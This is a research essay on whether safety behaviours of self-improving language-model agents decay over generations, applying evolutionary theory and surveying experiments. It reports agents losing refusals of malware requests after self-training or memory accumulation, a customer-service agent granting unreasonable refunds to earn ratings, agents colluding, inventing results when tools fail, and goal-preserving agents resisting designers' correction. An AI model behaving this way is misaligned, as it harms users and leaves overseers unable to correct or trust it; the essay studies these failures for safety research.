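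Training directly on harmful examples may do deeper damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), this training rotated the models' internal directions for harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees and reduced the probability that a response began with a refusal from 52–92% to 3–7%. But Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training on harmful requests hardly affected the recognition of harm. A rotated direction could also still carry the same information in a form that a probe made before the training can't detect.

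### Tests that distinguish them

A refusal rate can't show whether a model that complies with harmful requests no longer recognises the harm or recognises it and complies anyway. The tests below could show which, and the last one does the same for a behaviour stored in code.

| Test | Machinery intact | Machinery lost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the model's state at the end of a harmful request | The old probe works, or a new one does | Both fail |
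| Push the internal state towards refusal | The model refuses | The push has little effect, or the output becomes nonsense |
| Retrain on a few examples of refusals | Refusal returns faster than a model without safety training learns it | Refusal takes about as long as in that model |
| Run the approval function directly on a proposed deletion | The function asks | The function fails or no longer exists |

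Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, so a model could pass a test of one and fail a test of the other. Copying a few layers back from the original model, as Zong and colleagues copied layers between models, could then help locate the damage.

Yu and colleagues found that models without safety training already contain weak refusal circuits, so a model might recover quickly in the retraining test even if it had lost everything that safety training added. The test must therefore compare its recovery with that of a model that never had safety training, preferably the exact model from which the developer built the agent.

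The result also affects how urgent a repair is. Machinery that no longer produces a behaviour keeps decaying unless something else uses it. Forni and colleagues cite simulations in which the chance of reactivating a long gene falls sharply after about a million years, while short regulatory sequences can remain restorable for tens of millions of years. In an agent, the next model to tidy the program may take an uncalled approval function for dead code and delete it, so the function is easiest to reconnect before then.

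## Does mutational decay apply to software that designs its successors?

A language model that tidies an agent's code might also keep an uncalled approval function, if a comment explains its purpose. Random mutation takes no account of what a gene is for. The claim that unselected safety behaviours decay therefore needs a separate defence for software. It rests on four premises:

1. Descendants inherit the behaviour in a form that changes can reach.
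2. Changes break the behaviour more often than they repair it.
3. Selection doesn't remove the broken versions.
4. The process runs for many generations.

The mutator bacteria in Lenski's flasks met all four conditions for many of their unused abilities, but each condition is easier to dispute when an intelligent editor makes the changes.

### Exact copying

Cells copy DNA very accurately but still make mistakes. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, cites a rate of at most about one mutation per ten billion letters per generation for cells with a nucleus. Computers can check that a copied file matches the original, so copying alone won't wear out a safety behaviour. The behaviour can decay only if something edits the agent or changes its surroundings.

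Self-improving agents do edit themselves, though, and they sometimes copy code by writing it out again. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so the language model had to reproduce even the lines it wasn't changing. If the model dropped or garbled one line in 5,000, a one-line instruction would survive 100 rewrites 98% of the time, but an approval step that needs all of its 20 lines would survive only 67% of the time. Later agents gained a tool that replaces individual strings, which should have made these errors rarer.

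A behaviour can disappear even if its code stays the same. Suppose an approval function runs when the agent uses the shell command that deletes files, and a later version of the agent deletes files through a new tool instead. Every descendant of that version inherits an exact copy of the function, but it never runs.

Exact copying lets a designer exempt a behaviour from editing. If the agent can't modify the file that contains the approval step, and every deletion has to go through that step, the first premise is false for that behaviour.

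### Edits with a purpose

An intelligent editor chooses what to change, so the breakage rate m depends on what it pays attention to. The rate is the product of two chances:

$$m=h\times b$$

Here h is the chance that an edit changes the behaviour's code, and b is the chance that such an edit breaks the behaviour. For random edits, h is roughly the behaviour's share of the program's code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes changes reads the log of a failed task, so h depends on whether the behaviour seems to have contributed to the failure.

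The table below compares three cases for a 20-line approval step in a 2,000-line program. It assumes that half of the edits to the step break it and none restore it. The values of h for directed edits are invented.

| Type of editing | h | m | Lineages that still ask after 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 0.005 | 78% |
| Directed, and the step never appears in a log | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 98% |
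| Directed, and the step appears to cause failures | 5% | 0.025 | 28% |

Directed editing can protect a behaviour or speed up its loss. A behaviour that never comes up may last longer than it would under random mutation, because the editor has no reason to look at it. But the editor is likely to change a behaviour that interferes with the agent's tasks, so that behaviour may disappear sooner.

This changes the earlier calculations, which treated the breakage rate m and the cost c as independent. If a behaviour lowers the score, a directed editor may also try to remove it, so a higher c brings a higher m. The behaviour could then disappear quickly even in a population too small for selection to have much effect.

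Directed edits can also make repairs more common. If edits break the approval step in 1% of generations, and an editor restores a missing step in 5%, the share of agents that ask for approval settles at about 83%. But the editor has to know that the step is missing. It could learn this from a written list of required behaviours, but not from the log of a benchmark that involves no deletions.

### Agents that preserve their goals

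An agent may take a safety behaviour into account even if the benchmark doesn't measure it. An agent that values asking before it deletes files has a reason to reject a successor that wouldn't ask. Omohundro (2007) argued on similar grounds in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number representing how desirable it is.

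In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro says that evolution and economic competition act only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, while a self-improving system could consider every weakness it might have. Such a system could therefore use foresight to maintain a safety behaviour through generations in which no test requires it.

One unusual exception Omohundro allows for is that a system might delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use, if storing the function takes up significant resources. A rule for a rare emergency might be one such part. Omohundro thought such deletion unlikely, but it resembles the loss of unused bacterial genes, which selection may remove because copying them uses energy.

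Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the goal-preservation argument holds. In their model, each action does something in the world and also installs the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the agent will follow next. The agent that preserves its goals gives an action a the value

$$Q(a)=\mathrm{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}+\gamma\,V_{\text{now}}(\pi_{\text{next}})\right]$$

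E is the expected value, and u_now is the utility of the immediate result, measured by the agent's current utility function. π_next is the policy that the action installs, and V_now is the value of following that policy from then on, measured by the same function. γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the distant future. Everitt and colleagues proved that if this agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under its original utility function.

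The proof requires the agent to foresee how a change will affect its behaviour and to judge the result by its current goals. Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum whatever happens. Using the bug is its best option if it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, but if it judges by its current function, it will leave the bug alone, because using it would make its future self win fewer games. An agent that doesn't foresee how a modification will affect its later actions is indifferent between modifications, and may damage itself by accident.

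*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof, which assumed that an agent modifies itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their agent can choose freely among equally good policies. Their theorem therefore protects only what the utility function values. If the function gives no weight to asking, a policy that includes asking may be only as good as one that doesn't, and the agent could switch from the first to the second. Requiring a strict improvement would block that switch unless it was combined with a useful edit.

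The guarantee also doesn't cover situations that the agent's own choices would never lead to. An optimal agent might expect never to delete the wrong file, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would keep a routine for reporting that mistake. Real agents need such routines because they make mistakes.

Goal preservation does not always make an agent safer. Everitt and colleagues note that their goal-preserving agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. Such an agent might still refuse harmful requests after it has stopped accepting correction.

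Today's coding agents fit this model poorly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop never checks whether a child agent will still ask before deleting something, so the system is closer to the agent that damages itself by accident. The underlying language model could probably predict the effect if prompted, though.

### Checking a successor

An agent that values a behaviour still has to work out whether its successor will have it. *Tiling agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes this problem for agents that create similar or better versions of themselves, which then do the same. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project proposal, frames it as finding out when agents that can modify themselves will preserve properties, including those relevant to safety.

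Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on formal proofs. Suppose a parent and its successor reason from the same axioms. To trust the successor in general, the parent must prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this, because it implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The parent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could then approve only one with even weaker axioms. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

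*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* instead uses expected utility and considers an agent that can't perfectly predict its own future choices. If the agent's prediction error is at most ε, one can show only that no self-modification looks better by more than ε. A safety behaviour worth less than ε to the agent would therefore have no protection, much as selection barely acts on effects below the drift limit.

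An agent would probably test its successors. Suppose edits break the habit of asking in 1% of successors, and each parent catches nine out of ten broken successors and tries again. The breakage rate then falls to about 0.1%, and after 100 generations 90% of lineages still ask, compared with 37% without testing. But if the testing step is editable, as it could be in Hyperagents, it may break too. If it breaks in 1% of generations and nothing restores it, 68% of lineages still ask after 100 generations.

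### People as breeders

People set the tests in a self-improvement run and can discard its results. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would still favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and then answer it.

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many different AI systems, developers copy and adapt features of existing ones, and some systems spread more than others. Natural selection typically produces creatures that seek resources and their own survival. Altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as between relatives or where others return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that these conditions would hold between people and AI systems that surpass them in every respect. Competition would also push companies and governments to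 hand decisions to the most effective agents, which would tend to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. This could happen quickly because AI generations can be very short.

This is a prediction of reversed selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI developers borrow ideas from one another, make large changes in one step and can partly predict what a change will do. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep.

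Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, partly because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning, which includes breeding, applies to AI, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on the narrower meaning, in which selection is blind.

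Boudry and Friederich don't think that market competition makes selection blind. Airlines compete, yet flying has become safer, because passengers and regulators demand safety and accidents can ruin a company. Nuclear power has also become safer. They accept that AI has more uses than these technologies, and so more ways to go wrong, and that its developers understand it less well. But they point out that people bred animals successfully long before they knew about DNA.

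Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for aggression. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human control. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has become a test case for this distinction. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that it moves AI closer to evolution without a breeder. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is still domesticated, because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce.

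Boudry is right about who controls the system, but a breeder maintains only the traits that affect the breeder's choices. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, those choices depend on solved programming problems. *The Selfish Machine?* mentions potato breeders who accidentally produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again. The breeders' full control over which plants reproduced didn't prevent this.

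The domestication argument therefore answers Hendrycks better than it answers the decay argument. Selfishness would need selection in its favour, whereas an approval step can disappear without any selection against it. Whether people remove the versions that lack this step depends on whether they check for it. Flying became safer partly because crashes are obvious, but a missing approval step has no visible effect until the agent deletes something it should have asked about.

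Boudry and Friederich expect testing and regulation to subject AI systems to many kinds of selection. This is plausible for systems that companies sell, since customers and regulators will care about more than coding scores. But a self-improvement run could go through dozens of generations before anyone tests the result for safety.

### Fewer but larger changes

Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. A safety behaviour can disappear within a hundred generations if edits break it often enough.

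A fair objection to the fourth premise is that an intelligent designer might not need that many generations. But larger changes probably carry a larger risk. Ten redesigns, each with a 10% risk of losing the behaviour, would leave it in 35% of lineages, about the same as 100 edits with a 1% risk each.

An agent designed from scratch inherits nothing automatically. Unless its designer includes the behaviour, it will not ask before deleting, so the danger is omission rather than gradual decay. A written specification that every new version must meet would address this better than more careful editing.

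### Harris's tree of programs

Harris's mathematical model combines directed design with human control. People determine each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive, but they don't control which successors it designs. This is a model of domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

Harris starts from a biological model in which organisms mutate back and forth among a limited number of genotypes, and replaces the genotypes with an infinite tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

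A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its lineage grows per generation:

$$g=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z(s)^{1/s}$$

Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from a single program. Suppose working programs in one family have a fitness of 1, but only 60% of their offspring work. Working programs in another family have a fitness of 0.8, and 90% of their offspring work. If broken offspring leave no descendants, the exponents are 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Harris proved that a group takes over if its exponent is higher than the rest of the population's, so the second family takes over even though its working programs have lower fitness.

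A safety behaviour could survive even if the test used for selection doesn't measure it. For example, a habit of checking edits before keeping them might not raise an agent's own score, but it could raise the share of its offspring that work. Selection would then favour the habit in later generations. Refusing to write malware would give no such advantage on a benchmark of ordinary bugs.

The takeover theorem also implies that a neutral behaviour will die out if edits can break it but never repair it. Suppose all agents have a fitness of 1, and edits remove the habit of asking from 1% of offspring. The group that asks then has an exponent of 0.99, compared with 1 for the group that doesn't. Harris proved the theorem, but applying it to a safety behaviour is an inference.

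Harris also showed that average fitness need not rise. If a program designs only one kind of successor, slightly less fit than itself, and each successor does the same, selection has no alternatives to choose from and fitness falls in every generation. Even a behaviour that increases fitness could therefore disappear if programs stop designing successors that have it.

### What locking changes

Harris considers two conditions that limit this decline. The weaker one is that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. If this holds and fitness has an upper limit, then in the long run the geometric mean of the population's average fitness over the generations can't stay below η times the highest reachable fitness. But a successor can be as fit as its parent while lacking a behaviour that doesn't affect fitness, so this condition doesn't protect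 such a behaviour.

Under the stronger condition, called η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of itself. Harris proved that if fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, and locked copies take over the population.

A locked copy keeps all of its parent's safety behaviours, but fitter programs may still outnumber it. Suppose the original agent asks before deleting and has a fitness of 1, while an improved descendant doesn't ask and has a fitness of 2. If equal numbers of locked copies of each start reproducing together, the descendant's copies outnumber the original's by about 1,000 to 1 after ten generations.

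Once fitness stops improving, however, locking can halt the decay. Take a population in which every agent asks and already has the highest possible fitness. In each generation, unlocked agents produce locked copies with probability η, and edits break the habit in a fraction m of their other offspring, with no repairs. Harris did not derive a formula for this case, but the rules of the model imply that the share of agents that ask will settle at

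$$p_\infty=\frac{\eta}{\eta+m-\eta m}$$

With m = 0.01, the long-run share of agents that still ask is 92% if η is 0.1 and about 50% if η is 0.01. Without locking, it would fall to zero. But the agents must first reach the highest fitness. If that takes 50 edits, each with a 1% chance of breaking the habit, 61% of agents still ask when improvement stops, which lowers the long-run share with η = 0.1 from 92% to 56%.

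The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive provides part of this protection because it keeps old versions unchanged. But it doesn't meet the locking condition, since an archived agent that becomes a parent produces a modified child.

Harris's model also leaves out the merging of code from different lineages, which Boudry and Friederich expect to be common in AI. Merging could restore a lost safety behaviour by copying it from a lineage that still has it, or it could spread a component that bypasses the behaviour.

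## What experiments on self-evolving language-model agents have found

Researchers usually call self-improving agents "self-evolving". In most experiments on them, some safety behaviour weakens while the agent gets better at its tasks, but few of the experiments show why. The cause could be relaxed or reversed selection. It could also be forgetting, where learning something new overwrites an old behaviour. Relaxed selection lets forgetting build up, so the two often occur together. But forgetting can happen without selection, and the same amount of change would do the same damage if someone picked the surviving versions at random.

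### Models that retrain themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the widest range of experiments, on agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. For the weights, they studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results of running the code. They compared four published models trained this way with the versions from before the training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. One 7-billion-parameter model went from 64.0% to 59.5%, a difference of only 18 answers. But all four models also got worse on two other sets of harmful requests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a separate run of 200 training steps, tested every ten steps, the decline was gradual.

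Refusal rates fell much more for malware requests. The two models specialised in code refused 31.3% and 32.5% of these requests before the self-training, and 0.6% and 5.0% after it. The problems the models set themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful, but they all called for code. Training on them probably taught the models to answer every programming request with a program instead of refusing some.

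Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three small chat models for 500 steps with either Absolute Zero or a similar method, EVOL-RL. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests before training and around 70–75% afterwards. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and later levelled off. Had the decline continued at its early rate, they would have refused about 60% by step 500. Biologists expect early losses like these when improvements cause the damage, but the models may also simply have changed most at the start of training.

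In another experiment, Liu and colleagues identified a set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that drove refusal, and added a training penalty for changing their activity. The refusal rate then stayed above 95%, and the models improved at reasoning about as much as they had without the penalty. If the models had been gaining reasoning ability by giving up refusal, protecting refusal should have reduced the gain. Most of the loss of refusal therefore looks like a by-product of training rather than something the reward favoured. However, the protected models also refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

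Shao and colleagues found another sign of forgetting. They collected the correct solutions that a code model had produced during self-training and trained the original model to imitate them, without rewards. Safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-training. Shao and colleagues suggest that optimisation pressure may be the root cause, but safety fell further without rewards, which fits forgetting at least as well. The comparison is imperfect because the imitation data contained only correct solutions and the two methods may have changed the weights by different amounts.

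### A study that found no loss

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) examined six models trained by attempting mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers. This training resembles Absolute Zero, except that people supplied the problems. The share of harmful answers, averaged over five sets of harmful requests, fell by 3.2 percentage points, but it rose by about 25 points in two models trained to imitate worked solutions.

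Cho and colleagues explain the first result with a formula that closely resembles the Price equation. Suppose a model has several ways of answering a prompt, and each has a probability g of being correct and a probability s of being safe. Training makes the more successful ways more common by giving each a weight of $w=e^{g/\beta}$, where β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The average safety of the answers then changes by at most

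$$\frac{\left|\mathrm{Cov}(s,\,w)\right|}{\mathrm{E}[w]}$$

Here w corresponds to fitness, so this is the size of the Price equation's selection term. If safe ways of answering are as likely to be correct as unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged.

However, the formula has no transmission term, so it assumes that training only changes how common the existing ways of answering are. In a real model, practice on mathematics changes weights that also help to produce answers to harmful requests. The proof therefore shows when selection will leave safety unchanged, but it does not cover forgetting.

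The average also combines models that changed in opposite directions. On the largest set of requests, one mathematics model went from 62.6% harmful answers to 38.0%, which pulled the average down. A 32-billion-parameter chat model, which had started with the fewest harmful answers, went from 9.9% to 15.7%. Cho and colleagues' results therefore conflict less with the others than they first appear to. In their own training runs, they also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point and stopped training early. The EVOL-RL objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, has no such penalty, which may explain part of the difference in results.

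### Memories of finished tasks

Many agents improve without retraining by storing notes on past tasks and reading them before new ones. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through 50 SWE-bench problems in three rounds and turn its experience into written strategies. Its solve rate rose from 46% to 60%. They then put the strategies into the prompt and asked for malware. The refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced what the judge counted as a successful attack.

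The agent's weights had not changed, so the model had not lost its ability to refuse. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing agents that had collected memories only from harmless tasks. They used seven models, two web benchmarks and one simulation of household tasks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web browsers, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

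A longer prompt can make a model less careful whatever it contains, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with equally long extra detail in the instructions. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the BrowserART requests without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the longer instructions. Retrieving more memories at a time also made the agents less safe. The content of the memories was evidently responsible. Removing them from the prompt restored most of the refusals, so in the terms used earlier, the agents had lost the expression of the behaviour but kept the machinery.

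The memories described how to complete tasks and contained no examples of refusing, because none of the tasks had called for a refusal. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories involved were instructions for carrying out an action, such as opening a container and placing an object inside.

In some cases, though, the agent had mainly learned from the memories how to format its output correctly. These made up 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and at most 17% of the browser cases. The agent had previously failed at a harmful task because of a formatting problem and now succeeded, so it had become more competent without losing any safety behaviour. An attack success rate counts both refusals and failed attempts as unsuccessful attacks, so part of the decline in safety measured in these studies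 may reflect greater competence rather than decay.

The same problem affects Shao and colleagues' test of SEAgent, a self-trained agent that operates a computer. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, but it had also become much better at ordinary computer tasks. The later agent did carry out some harmful instructions that the original had explicitly refused, so some of the safety loss was real.

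In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, when agents kept adding memories as they worked, harmful completions rose sharply at first and then stayed high. In longer runs, of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Zhao and colleagues also gave agents memories from 50 harmful tasks. Memories of refusing those tasks limited the increase in harmful completions, even when mixed with memories of complying, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

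Memories may also affect honesty about failure. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that required tools, made sure the tools didn't work, and counted how often the models invented a result. With a memory of about 1,300 plans, the rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3% in one model and from 60.0% to 70.0% in the other. Each rise amounts to only three more invented results, which could easily be chance.

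### Rewards for dropping a safeguard

In other experiments, agents did better by abandoning the desired behaviour. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a bad shortcut had earned high ratings. The seven models they tested behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average when given this history, and in none without it.

Agents sometimes kept the safe behaviour when the stakes were high. In one case, a user who had been shot asked whether to go to hospital, and the history showed that patients had given low ratings to advice to go. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call the emergency services and said the low ratings must have come from less serious cases.

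Shao and colleagues had written these histories themselves, so they also simulated a customer-service agent that built up its own history over 100 rounds. They tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings, so this one event changed its answers to many later customers. The experiment covered one business setting and used ten queries per test, so it shows that safe behaviour can be lost suddenly, but not how often this happens.

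Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, set the rewards directly. In one experiment, a model solving mathematics problems could run code, which reduced its reward by 0.7 units, or reason unaided, which reduced it by 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. If the model could solve a simple problem either way, running code halved its net reward, from 1.0 to 0.5. On a hard problem, running code was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

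Han and colleagues had agents gather experience on simple problems, then tested them on hard ones. Over five rounds, a model specially trained to use code went from using it on 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without the special training, the same model's accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%. Skipping the code harmed nobody here, but running code is a form of checking, and the agents used it less on problems where they still needed it.

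In each round, the specially trained model lost between 17% and 28% of its remaining code use, a nearly constant rate of decay. Lin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that alignment collapses once it passes a threshold, but the decline in code use was steadier than that.

Han and colleagues' second experiment does have a threshold, because they built one into the rules. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20%, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had chosen and earned.

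Training against collusion had reduced its starting rate from 76.8% to 35.7% in the version where four colluders were enough. Over the next rounds, collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough and fell, often to nearly zero, when six or eight were needed. Only the number needed had changed, so the rewards determined whether collusion rose or fell. This is the clearest evidence that reversed selection can undo a trained behaviour and that selection in favour of the behaviour can strengthen it. The sample was small, with seven games of eight agents giving only 56 decisions per round. The agents also copied successful choices rather than reproducing.

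Training had a more lasting effect in a third experiment, in which groups of agents bargained over a value that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. Over six rounds, untrained agents increasingly made proposals that went against their own side. Agents trained for their roles seldom did so in any round.

### Workflows and tools

Shao and colleagues also used AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, to improve an agent's score on short programming problems. Over 20 iterations, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On requests for malware, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

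The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each task, and then a model selected an answer. This is almost exactly the danger suggested earlier for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a selector that picks working solutions discards refusals. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three are refusals in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. The observed refusal rate was 5.6%. Attempts at the same request probably resemble one another, which would leave more refusals than this rough estimate, but the workflow's structure could account for most of the drop even if the model was as likely to refuse as before.

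The same edit seems to have raised the score and suppressed refusal, as in antagonistic pleiotropy. But Shao and colleagues tested only the first workflow and the best one for safety. Testing the rejected workflows too would show whether those with higher scores also refused less.

Shao and colleagues' experiments on tools are harder to interpret as decay. Agents created a tool for one task and reused it in a similar but more sensitive one, and on average 65.5% of these cases were unsafe. When the researchers offered agents software projects with hidden malicious code, no model rejected more than 7.3% of them. These are serious failures, but the experiments included no earlier stage at which the same agents had handled such cases safely, so the agents may never have had the behaviour.

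### Partial repairs

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. The table shows the share of safe responses for the retrained model and the share of refusals for the other two.

| What had changed | Repair | Before | After self-improvement | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | An instruction to treat memories as references and not as rules | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
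| Workflow | An instruction to the selector to avoid unsafe answers | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Retraining recovered about 70% of the loss, although that is only 13 answers out of 400. The two instructions recovered roughly a quarter of it. The instruction about memories did not reduce the number of programming problems the agent solved, so it would put an agent at little disadvantage in a system that selects for solved problems.

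Asking agents to assess a software project's safety before turning it into a tool produced the largest improvement, raising the best model's rejection rate from 7.3% to 69.0%. The model could evidently already recognise much of the malicious code, but did not look for it unless told to.

### Evolution or chance?

An agent can respond differently to the same request on different occasions, so some apparent losses of safety behaviour may be due to chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by pairing each self-improving agent with a copy that could not change. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of 48 sequences began with five tasks that encouraged the agent to update its instructions, memory or tools, and ended with five safety tests during which it could not make updates.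 The agents received ordinary feedback on whether they had completed their tasks, and nobody attacked them.

Some of the updates caused problems later. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if the caller requested it, when it should have done so by default. Other updates let agents skip confirmation when they were asked for speed or completeness.

The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests. Their unchanging copies failed none, because Das and colleagues kept only tests that the copies passed. The researchers then revised these tests in search of versions that the self-improving agents would fail. A fairer comparison includes every version they tried. The self-improving agents failed 1,105 of those 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the copies failed 833 (24.3%). Only the self-improving agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the copy failed in 242.

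This difference is too large to be chance, but far smaller than the main result suggests. Even the larger set contains tests that the search had steered towards the expected pattern. Das and colleagues also favoured early tasks that produced updates relevant to the safety behaviour being tested. Their figures therefore can't show how often an ordinary update does damage.

The comparison with the unchanging copy rules out luck as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the safety failures come from selecting useful updates or from updating at all. Testing that would require another agent with just as many updates, kept whether or not they helped. One result suggests that updates can harm safety even when they aren't useful. When the model Kimi K2.5 rewrote its tools, it completed 12.5 percentage points fewer of the later tasks and still failed safety tests that its copy passed.

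*DoppelVet* (2026) comes closer to measuring a breakage rate. It studies updates that the agent's own test can't tell apart but that differ in safety, a very pure case of relaxed selection. In a loop of ten generations, 30.39% of runs lost some safety. If every generation carried the same independent risk, that risk would be about 3.6%, compared with the 1% used in most of the examples above. The true rate for ordinary updates could be lower, since the study focuses on these indistinguishable ones. An extra comparison before each update reduced the share of affected runs to 0.43%.

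*SafeEvolve* (2026) likewise describes a system that rejects updates if they let new attacks succeed. Such systems select for safety, so they can't show what happens to a behaviour that isn't selected for.

### Which mechanism fits each result

| Result | Closest fit | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals after self-training (Shao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | Forgetting under relaxed selection | Whether the rewards add to the loss |
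| Fewer refusals with memories of harmless tasks (Zhao and colleagues, Shao and colleagues) | Relaxed selection, with refusal suppressed but still present | Whether memories kept at random would have the same effect |
| Fewer refusals after a workflow search (Shao and colleagues) | Relaxed selection, with damage from a useful edit | Whether the rejected workflows refuse more |
| Refunds, less use of code, more collusion (Shao and colleagues, Han and colleagues) | Reversed selection | Whether it works the same way when agents have descendants |
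| Unsafe personal assistants (Das and colleagues) | A mixture of relaxed and reversed selection | How much each contributes |

Another argument for forgetting is that many of the chat models Cao and colleagues retrained refused less often, although nobody had selected among versions.

None of the experiments reproduces the slow accumulation of rare damage that Lin and colleagues warn about. Shao and colleagues' memory agent went through three rounds, Han and colleagues' agents through three to six, and the personal assistants through five tasks. If each generation had a 1% chance of losing a behaviour, 97% of lineages would still have it after three generations. A fall from 99.4% to 54.4% in three rounds must have another cause, such as one or two changes with large effects. The self-training runs lasted hundreds of steps, but each step slightly adjusted a single model, so these steps are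 not comparable to edits that can delete a whole function.

Most of the experiments also had no selection term to measure, because a single agent changed repeatedly and there was no population of rival versions to select from. AFlow compared alternative workflows, but the safety tests covered only two of them.

The most serious gap is that no experiment had a control arm in which agents changed as much as in the main experiment but nobody selected among them. Zhao and colleagues controlled for prompt length, and Das and colleagues controlled for chance. Shao and colleagues' imitation experiment came closest to the missing control, and its results suggested forgetting.

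### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment could start matched populations from one coding agent that asks before deleting files, and evolve them on three different benchmarks. In the first, no task involves a deletion, so asking has no effect on the score. In the second, some tasks involve deletions but nobody answers the agent's questions, so asking lowers the score. In the third, a simulated user answers promptly and a task fails if the agent deletes the wrong file without asking, so asking raises the score. Every population starts with the same behaviour, implemented by the same code, so any later difference must come from the benchmark.

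Each benchmark would need two arms. In one, agents with higher scores would be more likely to become parents. In the other, the researchers would pick parents at random from the agents that can still edit code, with the same model editing them in the same way. The researchers would also retest the original agent throughout to measure how much its answers vary by chance. A separate set of deletion tasks would show which agents still ask before deleting, and the researchers would have to keep those results out of parent selection and out of the logs that the editing model reads.

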